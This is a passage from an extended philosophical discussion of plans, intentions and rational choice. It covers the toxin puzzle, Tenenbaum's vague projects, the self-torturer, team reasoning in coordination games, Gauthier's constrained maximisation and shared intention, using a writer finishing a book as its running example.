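For the toxin puzzle, they treat forming the intention as a move in the decision tree. They require that an agent who plans to form an intention also plan to carry it out, and that her plan have the highest expected value. The most valuable path is to form the intention and not drink, which violates the first requirement. Forming the intention and drinking is worth less, so it violates the second. They prove that the same conflict arises, under some assignment of payoffs, whenever an agent can choose to form an intention and could later do something else.

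Philosophers disagree about whether the benefits of having an intention can ever be a good reason to form it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes the view that a person who deliberates can form an intention only by considering reasons for the action itself, and cites several philosophers who reject it. A variation on the two trains suggests that those philosophers are right. Suppose the writer's anxious mother will sleep better tonight if she hears that her daughter has settled on a train. Her mother doesn't care which, and won't mind if the plan changes tomorrow. The writer can easily decide on the coast train partly so that she can tell her mother, because she has sufficient reason to take that train anyway. The strong reason against drinking the toxin, rather than a general rule that such benefits never count, seems to block the intention to drink it.

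McClennen thinks a rational person can get the money. In his version, the machine also tests whether you can carry out the intention. A resolute chooser forms the intention, wins the million and drinks the toxin, because she ends up much richer with a policy of carrying out such plans than without one. Defenders of taking one box in Newcomb's problem reason similarly.

How plausible this is depends partly on what you would lose by carrying out the intention. Suppose the billionaire asks only that you intend to give him back $1 after he has paid you the million. You would be slightly better off keeping the dollar, so Kavka's reasoning implies, implausibly, that you still couldn't form the intention unless you had some other reason to hand it over. But most people would have such a reason, such as gratitude or a dislike of seeming petty. The smaller payment therefore makes McClennen's conclusion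 more attractive without showing that a past benefit is a reason to pay.

Bratman agrees with McClennen that people need to coordinate with their future selves, but thinks they should refuse to drink the toxin. By the afternoon, drinking it will obviously only make you ill, so his rule about obvious cases requires you to reconsider. The no-regret view gives the same answer and also explains why the party is different. The writer will be glad that she stayed at her desk, whereas someone who drinks the toxin will know that evening that she could have been well and just as rich.

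McClennen can object that if she reasoned this way she wouldn't have been rich, since the scanner would have found no intention to drink. Bratman partly accepts this when the question is how to design a machine. A designer can choose whichever policy works best over the machine's lifetime, which in some situations may be resolute choice, and doesn't have to justify the policy to the machine each time it applies. But a person with the glass in front of her can ask why she should drink, and the fact that a good designer would have made her drink doesn't give her much of a reason.

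## Can choosing the best option at each moment carry a long project through?

Most of the things that keep the writer from her book do no harm individually, unlike a party on the night before a deadline, which can leave her a chapter short. If she reads one more newspaper article before going back to work, the book will be no later and no worse. The same is true of the article after that, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish. Tenenbaum thinks decision theory can't explain how a rational person avoids this. He argues that a theory of instrumental rationality should start from long actions, such as writing a book, rather than from preferences and momentary choices.

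### The cake and the radio

Tenenbaum calls his alternative the Extended Theory of Rationality. Its input and output are both intentional actions, meaning things a person is doing on purpose. Under the theory, someone baking a cake should pursue means that are together sufficient for a cake, such as whipping the eggs and measuring the flour. She also should not pursue ends that she can't achieve together. He argues that the second requirement follows from the first, and the theory has no other basic principles.

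An action such as baking a cake can have gaps. The baker may turn on the oven, whip the eggs, listen to the radio for a minute and then measure the flour. Listening does nothing for the cake, but she is still baking while she listens, and her goal limits what she can do in the gaps. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, she will say she can't because she is baking a cake. Tenenbaum treats an intention for the future as an action whose gap comes at the beginning, so he thinks such intentions need no special rules.

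How long can she listen? Her end doesn't settle exactly how good the cake has to be or when it has to be ready, so there seems to be no exact millisecond at which stopping would save the cake and continuing would spoil it. Suppose that at every moment she would rather hear a little more. The argument then goes as follows:

1. One more millisecond of radio makes no difference to the cake, so she prefers to go on listening.
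2. The same is true at every moment, so if she always does what she prefers, she will never bake the cake.
3. A theory that required her always to do what she prefers would make her fail at her own end. She must therefore have permission to go back to baking even when she would rather listen.
4. If she had only permissions, she could ignore them all and still count as rational when there was no cake. She must therefore also have to use enough of them.
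5. No moment is the last one at which she can save the cake, so the theory can't require her to stop at any particular moment.

The requirement in step 4 applies to the afternoon as a whole, so the baker can be rational at every moment and still be irrational over the afternoon. Tenenbaum calls this the nonsupervenience thesis. It means that knowing whether she was rational at each moment isn't enough to tell whether she was rational over the afternoon.

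In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast such projects with buying milk on the way home. If the route has seven shops, nobody has to stop at any particular one, but someone who has passed six must stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches a comparable point at which she must work on the book or fail to finish it. She also has no reason to regret putting down the newspaper at four o'clock, even if she later realises she could have read another article and still finished the book.

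Simon saw satisficing as a method for agents that can't work out the best option. Tenenbaum thinks even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to settle for enough cake and enough radio, because no combination is best. Wherever the baker stopped, she would have preferred to stop slightly later. If there are finitely many stopping points, her preferences must then form a cycle, in which she prefers each point to the one before it but prefers an early point to the last. His argument therefore depends on whether such a cycle can be rational.

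### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) describes a medical device that passes electric current through the body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the man wearing it can try out different settings. The dial then returns to where it was, and he can leave it there or turn it up by one. He gets $10,000 for each increase, which is permanent.

He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he seems to have a good reason to take the money every week. But if he takes it for 1,000 weeks, or just over 19 years, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to setting 0. Quinn thought most people are like this man in some way, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

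One diagnosis is that the man's preferences are irrational. Money pumps are one argument for this. Another is that if setting 1,000 is worse for him than setting 0, at least one of the 1,000 steps must make him worse off. Suppose each payment adds 1 to his well-being and the extra pain from step n subtracts n/400. Step 400 then leaves him no better or worse off, and every later step makes him worse off. By the end he has gained 1,000 from the payments and lost about 1,251 from the pain.

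Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss an argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy that a step he can't feel can still make his pain worse. Arntzenius and McCarthy imagine that he describes his pain many times at each setting. He might choose "moderately painful" over "slightly painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% of the time at the next. This would be evidence that the second setting hurts more, even if he can't tell the two apart when he compares them.

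Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now. This reply seems weak, because he will wear the device for years and the frequencies are evidence of how it will feel. Their better case doesn't depend on imperceptible differences. Suppose each cigarette has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing lung cancer. The risk from 400 cigarettes is about 0.4%, but the risk from 20 a day for 40 years is about 95%. Many people think one cigarette is worth the risk and a lifetime of heavy smoking isn't. But if every cigarette is equally enjoyable, the smoker faces the same trade-off each time, so under expected utility theory she should either smoke at every opportunity or never smoke. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly rational. A defender of the theory could say that the pleasure fades, so the best number could lie in between, but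 it would be odd if her rationality depended on that.

Their other objection concerns single offers. Barry's chronic back pain is as bad as the pain from the device at a setting where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't notice, and they will make no further offers. It seems permissible for him to take the money. But expected utility theory evaluates a step the same way whether or not it belongs to a series, so it implies that if the step would be a mistake for the self-torturer, the injection is a mistake for Barry.

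A defender of the theory can accept this. Just after the best stopping point, the harm from a step only slightly outweighs the payment, and our intuitions may be too coarse for us to notice the loss. This reply is less convincing at higher settings of the dial. In the numerical example, the harm from step 900 is more than twice what the payment is worth, and it is hard to believe that someone who takes a large sum for a change he can't feel has made such a bad trade.

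A second diagnosis, which White (2017) calls the most common approach, is that the self-torturer needs a plan. He should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and then stop there, perhaps at setting 300, where he would have $3 million and perhaps a mild ache. But when he gets there, he will prefer 301. A defender of resolute choice will tell him to stop because that was his plan. Bratman's appeal to later regret is less helpful, since one more step would make the self-torturer $10,000 richer and he would feel no different. He might fear that if he changes his plan once, he will keep changing it, but this gives him no reason to stop at 300 if he is sure he would stop at 301. White finds both this approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete.

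In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that each advance would satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put. But he argues that advancing may still not be what the man ought to do, because it can fail some other condition that such an act must meet.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that no single step is wrong. The self-torturer wants money and a life relatively free of pain, and neither end is fully determinate. Each week he may either take the money or refuse it for the sake of a relatively pain-free life. He has to refuse at some point before the pain is clearly unacceptable, though no week is the last in which he can do so. Barry's injection isn't part of a series that threatens a relatively pain-free life, so Barry has no similar reason to refuse it.

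They also describe an amnesiac who forgets the earlier steps each week and doesn't expect any more offers. He ends up in the same agony as the self-torturer but doesn't seem to have been irrational. The contrast is good evidence for their view because the two men have the same preferences and choices, and differ only in whether they know that the choices form a series.

### Is there a best number of Sundays?

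A decision theorist has a simpler reply about the writer. The writer doesn't need to know which day off would ruin the book, because she can work with the chance that any given day off will. Suppose she has 50 free Sundays, an acceptable book is worth 100 to her, and each Sunday off is worth 2.

| Sundays worked | Chance of an acceptable book | Expected value of the book | Value of Sundays off | Total |
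|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| 35 | 0.88 | 88 | 30 | 118 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 95 | 20 | 115 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 99 |

The best of these is 35, because five more Sundays at her desk would add 7 to the expected value of the book but take away free time worth 10. Tenenbaum says that if there is an exact last moment for the baker to stop listening, she can't know when it is, but this kind of calculation requires only credences about when it is. The reply works well in the radio case, because a millisecond of listening is worth so little that even a tiny risk to the cake can outweigh it. It is less persuasive for the self-torturer, who gets a large payment at every step.

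*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) suggests that ends such as writing a book are graded, not vague. On this view, it would be strange for a writer to aim for some vague standard of "good enough". If she just wants the book to be as good as possible, given everything else she cares about, each extra hour of work may improve it slightly.

Tenenbaum agrees that an end can be realised better or worse. Someone building a house should use bricks instead of straw when nothing else is at stake, even if a straw house would be acceptable. He also allows preferences in two other cases. A person can prefer one of two hikes because it is better for every end she has in going. She can also have a further end of putting one pursuit before another, as Tenenbaum puts his children's welfare before watching football.

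But Tenenbaum denies that people's ends settle every trade-off between them. He asks whether a life in which he reads 3,182 novels and barely does his job is better than one in which he reads 3,181 and does it slightly better. Similarly, the writer may have no answer to how much lower a chance of finishing the book she would accept for a Sunday off. Under the Toleration Constraint, a theory of instrumental rationality shouldn't require her to find one. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a single best number of Sundays, but a decision theory that permits incomplete preferences could also allow several acceptable numbers. Tenenbaum replies that such theories still start from the wrong attitudes, namely preferences.

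Decision theorists can also apply preferences to whole courses of action. The writer then compares entire years, and she prefers one in which she works 35 Sundays and finishes to one in which she reads the newspaper every week and doesn't finish. That explains what is wrong with never working, but it doesn't give her a reason to work today, since she could take today off and still work 35 Sundays. Comparing whole courses of action doesn't remove the self-torturer's cycle either, because he still prefers stopping at 301 to stopping at 300.

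The argument for the baker also resembles an ancient paradox, the sorites. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap, but a million grains make one. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if vague projects merely produce examples of this paradox, they give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. He thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument doesn't extend to most vague projects and fails for the self-torturer too. Tenenbaum maintains that repeated gambles can produce the same difficulty without a vague threshold, as the smoking example suggests. Elson's objection therefore seems more damaging to the baking example, which depends on there being no last safe moment, than to the smoking example.

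### How does anyone do enough?

In 2023 the journal *Philosophical Inquiries* published five responses to Tenenbaum's theory, along with his replies. One of the critics, Mayr, imagines taking *War and Peace* to the beach. At every moment he would rather swim or relax than read. The theory requires him to read often enough to finish the novel, but it never requires him to read at any particular moment, so he doubts that it can guide him.

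Tenenbaum replies that "do it enough times" is all the guidance there is. He compares the reader to a skydiver at the open door of a plane. She has to jump before the plane turns back, but no theory of rationality could specify the exact moment to bend her knees.

An ideal agent would work often enough without a policy, an ability Tenenbaum calls the virtue of practical judgement. Most people also need what he calls intermediate policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. A stricter policy, such as never leaving home on Wednesdays between nine and seven, makes it easier to avoid mismanaging a project but rules out more activities. If a writer expects that she would waste the year without a policy, adopting one is a means to finishing her book, and the theory requires her to take sufficient means.

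Sarah Paul points out that the best policy may be stricter than the theory can justify. People who allow themselves occasional lapses often take too many, so the writer may do best to treat every missed session as a mistake, even though a single missed session isn't one. Tenenbaum can accept this as practical advice, but it brings him closer to Bratman, who also judges habits of sticking to plans by their long-run results.

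Paul also asks about people who keep changing their ends. Tenenbaum's example is Shifter, who sets out to find the Holy Grail, hears that a terrifying rabbit is in the way, and decides she doesn't need the Grail. She never neglects the means to an end she still has, so she complies with all the theory's principles. Tenenbaum says she nevertheless has an instrumental vice, cowardice, which limits the ends she can pursue.

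Paul thinks this takes the theory beyond rationality in action. She also notes that being unable to pursue some ends can be useful to someone prone to temptation. Tenenbaum replies that his odd way of holding a pen prevents him from using fountain pens. This would be lucky if he were allergic to ink pots, but it would still limit his ability to write. The analogy supports calling cowardice a limitation, but in making it Tenenbaum also concedes that someone can follow every principle of the theory and still be less than ideally rational.

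### Andreou on wasted years and wasted money

Chrisoula Andreou agrees with much of Tenenbaum's view but doubts that someone can be irrational over a year without being irrational at any moment in it. Suppose the writer spends a Sunday in June watching television, as she has done every Sunday since January. Nothing she completes that afternoon is irrational. But she is also in the middle of frittering away the year, and Andreou suggests that this makes her irrational even then.

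Tenenbaum answers that some descriptions of an action are true only if the person completes it. A woman can be crossing a street even if she never reaches the other side, but she isn't killing someone who survives. He thinks frittering away a life is like killing in this respect. If the writer starts working hard in July and finishes the book, she wasn't frittering away the year in June. This seems right about the year, though a friend could still have truthfully told her in June that she was neglecting the book. Andreou agrees that the pattern explains what is wrong with the afternoon, so Tenenbaum could drop his stronger claim without much harm to the theory.

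Andreou's objection to satisficing is more serious. Suppose the self-torturer considers setting 0 satisfactory and setting 20 great. If rationality requires only a satisfactory result, he can stop at 0, which seems foolish. She proposes that when, for every option, the agent prefers some other one, he should choose from the highest category available. A bad option is then acceptable if all his options are bad or terrible, but a satisfactory one is not acceptable if he could have a great one.

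Tenenbaum accepts such categories within a single end, since a meal can be good or superb. He doubts they apply to combinations of ends. He can't see what would make a mixture of money and pain "great" other than the strength of the person's desires, which he thinks has no place in the theory. But people often judge a whole year as good or bad without being able to rank every possible year. If the writer can do that, Andreou's proposal gives her better guidance than "good enough" does, without requiring her to have a utility function.

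Tenenbaum and Andreou also disagree about Larry, who is choosing between becoming a professional footballer and staying at home with his children. He can't rank the two lives, and a difference of $200 wouldn't change that. He decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net. Ten minutes later he decides to stay at home, which requires a $200 instructional DVD. Tenenbaum thinks Larry isn't irrational as long as he still has enough money. Andreou thinks he has made a mistake, because he could have had the same life and kept $200. She seems to be right. Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down would have saved Larry the money without requiring him to rank the two lives.

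### Doing and trying

Brunero questions whether instrumental rationality always concerns actions already under way. A swimmer intends to race tomorrow and knows he has to register before a deadline that is about to pass, but he doesn't intend to register. He seems irrational even if he hasn't done anything about the race. Tenenbaum could say that the swimmer's intention is the opening gap of a longer action. Brunero replies that if the swimmer never takes a step, there is no action for the gap to belong to. Tenenbaum answers that turning down a party for the sake of the race would count as a step. If the swimmer does nothing, any incoherence may lie in his beliefs about what he will do.

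A larger problem arises when people don't know whether they can achieve their ends. During the pandemic, Tenenbaum was preparing to travel to Rio de Janeiro when he realised he didn't know whether he could get there and back on the dates available. On his theory, he could then no longer be travelling to Rio, only trying to. Paul objects that someone can have the end of writing a successful book without knowing whether she can do it. She adds that a person trying to run a marathon won't stay out all night beforehand. Staying out may be compatible with trying but not with finishing, so the runner's standard comes from the end of finishing the race.

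Brunero raises a similar objection with the example of Patty, the head of a philosophy department, who wants permission to hire a logician. The only method she knows would work is blackmailing the dean, but she refuses to do that and lobbies a committee instead. She isn't taking means she knows to be sufficient to get the hire, yet she doesn't seem irrational. Tenenbaum says that her end is now to try to get the hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that. Brunero thinks Patty would reject this description because she wants to hire a logician, not just to try.

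Tenenbaum argues in his defence that no single rule about means covers both knowledge and uncertainty. Someone who wants a house and knows how to get one should take some sufficient means. If she is uncertain, requiring her to do whatever is most likely to work would be too strong, because it ignores her other ends, but requiring only something that might work would be too weak, because she could comply by chatting to a rich stranger who might buy her a house.

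Bratman's video game example supports the distinction. A player wins by hitting either of two targets, but the game shuts down if he is about to hit both. Since he will probably miss, it makes sense for him to aim at both, even though he knows he can't hit both. So it can be rational to try to do two incompatible things even when it would be irrational to actually pursue both as ends. Tenenbaum also uses the distinction to defend the common choices in Allais's problem. Someone who takes the guaranteed million knows that she will get it, so she isn't merely trying to make money, and her usual attitude to gambles need not apply.

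The writer, however, gave herself only a 50% chance of finishing if she worked in the evenings. On Tenenbaum's view, she would be trying to write the book, not writing it, and the same is probably true of most people with ambitious projects. Many of the cases for which he designed the theory therefore depend on his account of trying, which he admits he hasn't fully developed. On that account, she should prefer a likelier way of finishing to a less likely one, other things being equal. But the account doesn't determine whether she should risk failure for a better book or choose a safer, more modest one. She needs a further preference about risk to decide that, and Tenenbaum allows her to take one from expected utility theory or from Buchak.

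## What changes when a plan depends on what others plan?

Most of what the writer has been unsure about so far didn't depend on what anyone expected her to do. The work left on her book was the same whether or not she took leave. But some of her plans involve people who are also planning and have to guess what she will do.

Roy explains that an agent can form her expectations from her evidence and then choose if the result depends on the state of the world. But if it depends on another person's choice, she has to consider what he expects her to do, and he is in the same position. Her expectations depend on his, which depend on hers, and so on.

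Suppose the writer plans to work on Saturday with a photographer who is illustrating her book, but they forgot to agree on a place and can't reach each other. Together they could finish ten pages at the town archive or one page at the village museum. If they go to different places, they will finish nothing, because she needs his pictures and he needs her captions. The table shows the utility of each result.

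| | He goes to the archive (High) | He goes to the museum (Low) |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the archive (High) | 10 each | 0 each |
| She goes to the museum (Low) | 0 each | 1 each |

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. A player's best reply is the option with the highest expected utility, given what the others do or what she expects them to do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others'.

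If q is the writer's credence that the photographer will go to the archive, going there has an expected utility of 10q for her, and going to the museum has 1 − q. The archive is better if q is more than 1/11. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that he will go there, the archive is worth 0.5 to her and the museum 0.95, so the museum is her best reply.

Both going to the archive is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the museum. (In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random and goes to the archive with a probability of 1/11. This gives each of them about 0.91, which is worse than meeting at either place.)

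Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, argue that even if both players are perfectly rational and each knows that the other is, it doesn't follow that they should go to the archive, although that seems obvious. Each should go to the archive if they expect the other to go there, but the same is true of the museum. Both would rather meet at the archive, but each can choose only where to go, not where they meet. Yet in experiments the overwhelming majority of people choose High, the equivalent of the archive, even when the options have neutral labels.

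### What should we do?

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden think that people solve such problems by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" They call this team reasoning. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part. In Gold and Sugden's version, the writer would reason roughly as follows:

1. The photographer and I are a group of two.
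2. It is common knowledge between us that each of us thinks of the pair as a single agent.
3. It is common knowledge that each of us wants the best result for the pair.
4. It is common knowledge that our both going to the archive is the best combination.
5. So I should go to the archive.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The conclusion doesn't include the condition "if he goes too", so she avoids the regress.

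Gold and Sugden regard this as instrumental reasoning with a group as the agent. If the group has only one member, the steps describe ordinary individual reasoning. They think standard game theory can't express the second step, because it assumes that every agent is an individual. In that theory, even a completely unselfish player asks only what she herself should do. *What Is Team Reasoning?* explains that, on Sugden's account, a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it.

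Others think the individual account needs only a small repair. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added the principle of payoff dominance, under which rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the others. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but it is an extra axiom and doesn't explain how each player's pursuit of her own ends leads to that equilibrium.

Another repair appeals to salience, which is how much an option stands out. The writer can expect the photographer to notice that the archive is better for both of them, and any credence above 1/11 that he will go there is enough for her to go too. Even if she has no idea what he will do and gives each place a probability of 0.5, the archive is worth 5 to her and the museum 0.5. This repair is good enough for practical purposes, but it relies on how people tend to think and doesn't show that choosing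 the archive follows from their rationality alone. Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, gives the example of two friends who agree to meet in a museum's restaurant if they lose each other. The agreement may make the restaurant salient, but he thinks this doesn't explain why it would be a mistake to go to the reception area instead.

A simpler proposal is that the players needn't think about each other's beliefs. Guala, in *Solving the Hi-lo Paradox*, suggests that people can coordinate by simple means-ends reasoning. *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs* adds that in such games it doesn't help to think about the other player's beliefs, but it does help to think about the structure of preferences. On this view, the writer goes to the archive because she wants them both to be there.

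The proposal suits Hi-Lo but doesn't work in every game with a best result for everyone. Suppose anyone who goes to the archive alone must pay a large fee, which lowers their result from 0 to −100. Meeting there is still best for both, but going there now maximises the writer's expected utility only if she is at least 91% sure that the photographer will come. She would be foolish to ignore what he is likely to think. The example also makes payoff dominance less attractive. Team reasoning is safe here only if she can count on him to reason the same way.

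### The prisoner's dilemma

The writer and the photographer want the same thing, but in the prisoner's dilemma the players' interests partly conflict. Suppose the writer and a novelist agree to comment on each other's drafts. They will post their comments on the same day and don't expect to deal with each other again. Each can read carefully or just skim. The table lists the writer's utility first.

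| | Novelist reads carefully | Novelist skims |
|---|---|---|
| Writer reads carefully | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Writer skims | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

The writer and the novelist each do better by skimming, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to skim, although both would be better off if both read carefully.

Team reasoning can recommend careful reading. Binmore calls such conclusions "a wrong analysis of the wrong game", arguing that the utilities should already include everything that motivates the players. If the writer would rather read carefully when the novelist does, the payoff table is wrong and they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

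Gold and Sugden reply that the table shows what each player wants as an individual, which may differ from what she wants as a member of a pair. They also argue that changing her preferences isn't enough. Suppose both players care only about the average of their two results. That average is 8 if both read carefully, 6 if both skim, and 5 if only one reads carefully. The game now resembles Hi-Lo, and it is still an equilibrium for both to skim. To move to careful reading, the players also have to think of themselves as one agent.

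Bacharach treats this as a matter of psychology. In his view, a player can see the prisoner's dilemma as a problem "for me" or "for us", much as people can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Suppose each player has a probability w of seeing it as a problem "for us" and reading carefully, and otherwise skims. The pair can then expect an average of 6 − 2w + 4w², which is more than the 6 they would get by only skimming if w is more than 1/2, but not otherwise. So Bacharach's team reasoner should consider how likely the other player is to be one too.

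Sugden's version requires more assurance. A person who endorses team reasoning does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others endorse it and will act on it. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have signed up.

In anonymous experiments where people play once for money, 40% to 50% typically cooperate. This fits Bacharach's idea that people can see the game in two ways, but it is weak evidence against Binmore, because someone who gives up money may just care about the other player, in which case the money doesn't measure her utility.

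### Does it pay to keep agreements?

David Gauthier tried to justify cooperation without making the group an agent. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that a rational person would choose to become a constrained maximiser, someone who keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when breaking them would get her more. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever it pays. She may do better in a single exchange, but people who recognise what she is like won't cooperate with her.

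Whether constraint pays depends on how well people can judge one another. Suppose half the people the writer deals with are constrained maximisers, and constrained maximisers read carefully only for people they believe to be constrained too. With the utilities in the table above, her average results would be:

| How often people judge correctly | If she is constrained | If she is straightforward |
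|---|---|---|
| Always | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 90% of the time | 6.42 | 6.20 |
| 70% of the time | 5.38 | 6.60 |

Constraint is beneficial here only if people judge correctly more than about 87% of the time. Even then, keeping a particular agreement may not be rational. The writer benefits because the novelist expects her to read carefully. But when she sits down with the novelist's draft, her reading can no longer change how carefully the novelist reads, and skimming would still get her 10 instead of 8. As in the toxin puzzle, the benefit comes from having the intention, not from carrying it out.

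A disposition that makes someone act irrationally can also benefit them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that an armed robber can't gain anything by threatening him. Taking the drug is a good idea, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier therefore needs the further claim that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire, and Parfit's example is a strong reason to doubt that claim.

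Verbeek reports several related criticisms. J. David Velleman thinks that assuming people can decide how to decide begs the question. Holly Smith argues that if two people each commit to "I will cooperate if you will", neither is committed to cooperating. Claire Finkelstein objects that a disposition may produce an act without making it rational. She thinks people should instead evaluate an intention and its performance as a single package. The writer's best available package could be to intend to read carefully and then do so. But once she has the draft in front of her, she can still ask why she should read it carefully.

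Gauthier and McClennen think the orthodox model leaves out how an earlier commitment can be a reason to act. McClennen also complains that it treats other people's choices as mere "states of nature", like the weather. Gauthier later weakened his claim, accepting that someone with no place for morality in his life may have no reason to be moral, just as someone with no place for friendship has no reason to act as a friend. He still held that people who intend to cooperate conditionally have reasons that come from that intention.

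Constrained maximisation is good advice about what sort of person to become, at least among people who judge character well. But it doesn't show that the writer would be choosing the wrong means to her ends if she skimmed the draft. In ordinary life she would often have other reasons not to skim it, such as her reputation or the hope of another exchange.

### Making a book together

The writer and the novelist are trading favours, but she and the photographer are making a book together. Bratman's account of shared intention tries to say what that involves. As Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, present it, the account requires roughly the following:

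- Each intends that they make the book together.
- Each intends this partly because the other does.
- Each intends that they do it through plans that mesh, meaning that they can carry out both of their plans together.
- All this is common knowledge between them.

They can share an intention before they have worked out the details. If she wants the pictures on glossy pages in the middle and he wants them spread through the text, their present plans don't mesh, but they can still share an intention if both mean to settle on an arrangement they can carry out together. As they work, they respond to each other as duet singers do, and each is willing to help the other in at least some circumstances.

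Roy argues that the writer can intend something she can't do alone. An intention that "we" do something is still an individual intention, he says, and she can have it without any agreement. But he follows Bratman and Velleman in thinking that she is justified in forming it only if she knows the photographer would form the same intention if he learned of hers. In Hi-Lo, Roy's planners both intend to meet at the archive, because they intend the best result they can rationally expect. This doesn't guarantee that they will meet, since each also has to act on the intention.

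Bratman thinks his account goes beyond the strategic model, in which each person treats the other's intentions only as facts to consider when deciding what to do herself. In a shared activity, each also aims for the other's intention to succeed.

Gold and Sugden use a game called Hawk-Dove to argue that Bratman's basic conditions are too weak. Two people want the same resource. If one demands it all and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0. If both demand it all, they fight and get −5 each. If they share it, they get 2 each. Suppose both know that the first person always demands everything and the second always backs down. Each then plans around the other's intention, and their actions form a Nash equilibrium, but nobody would call this cooperation.

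Bratman's requirements that participants help and respond to each other do seem to exclude the case. Gold and Sugden object that he states these requirements only informally and assumes the understanding of cooperation he should be explaining. They think an intention is collective because of the team reasoning that produced it. Their objection is fair, but willingness to help still distinguishes the photographer from someone who backs down to avoid a fight. The two accounts can also support each other, since team reasoning can determine which combination of actions a pair should choose when they already share an intention, which the intention itself doesn't determine.

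Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond give a much thinner account in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They regard a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. They want to know when several simple AI systems might form an agent with goals that none of them has. Because the account doesn't require the members to understand one another, it is useful for prediction, but it can't explain what the writer and the photographer owe each other or why one might feel let down.

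### Getting someone to agree and reaching agreement

Suppose the writer needs her aunt's permission to print some family letters. She could offer money, wait until her aunt is in a good mood, or falsely say that the rest of the family has agreed. Choosing whatever is most likely to get a yes is what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas calls strategic action. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he contrasts it with communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an agreement based on reasons that each can accept or reject.

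If the writer acts communicatively, she claims that what she says about the letters is true, that it would be right to print them, and that she is sincere. Her aunt can challenge any of these claims, and the writer has to answer with reasons instead of pressure. She also has to be prepared to give up her plan to print the letters if her aunt convinces her that they should stay private.

Habermas thinks a model of strategic action can't express the difference between getting someone to agree and reaching agreement with her. A game theorist can represent the aunt's yes as the result of new beliefs or incentives, whether it came from an argument or a trick, and can add that the writer prefers an honest yes. That preference captures part of the difference, since many ends exclude some ways of achieving them. A chess player who wants to win fairly can't do so by cheating, but she can still plan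 strategically against her opponent. Unlike the chess player, the writer doesn't fix her goal in advance. Her aunt's reasons can change what she is trying to get them to agree on, whereas the utilities in a game's payoff table are fixed.

Habermas's critics doubt that real conversations are ever free enough from power for this contrast to be useful. The aunt may say yes because she relies on the writer to drive her to the hospital, even if neither of them mentions it. Habermas can reply that such a conversation falls short of the standard, but the writer may be unable to tell whether hers did.

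## What is wrong with intending an end and neglecting the means?

A plan can fail because of the planner alone. For example, a writer may intend to finish her book and think she needs to ask for leave to do it, but never intend to ask. Nearly everyone agrees that she has gone wrong, but philosophers disagree about what her mistake is and have found it surprisingly hard to say which rule she has broken.

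### The exact requirement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the failure as a combination of attitudes at a single time, t:

- She intends at t to E (finish the book).
- She believes at t that she will E only if she intends at t to M (ask for leave).
- She does not intend at t to M.

The wording is careful because many similar cases involve no fault. A man who intends to go to Alaska may know that a flight would get him there and still refuse to fly, because he plans to go by sea. He would be incoherent only if he thought he had to fly to get there.

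The belief must also be about *intending* the means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth knows that she has to cause pain, but she needn't intend the pain, because she will cause it anyway. She does have to intend to use her instruments, because she won't use them otherwise. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, gives the example of the Queen, who must be awake at six to catch a plane. She already intends to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she can be fully rational without also intending to be awake at six.

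The word "now" matters too, because some means can be intended later. A new doctoral student knows that she will get her degree only if she eventually intends to submit the final paperwork, but she needn't intend it yet if she trusts herself to form that intention when the time comes. Similarly, the writer could put off deciding about leave in January if her manager accepted requests until June.

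A harder case involves beliefs that fall short of certainty. A man believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but he thinks there is a tiny chance he could make it by bicycle. Some philosophers think he may rationally intend to arrive on time. Others would say he can only *aim* to arrive on time, not intend to, a distinction similar to Tenenbaum's between trying to do something and doing it.

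### The man in the burning hotel

In another example of Broome's, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames reach him.

None of his beliefs is false, so the case is a problem for Hume's view that a choice can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief. The case is extreme, but rage, grief, depression or distraction can have the same effect on anyone.

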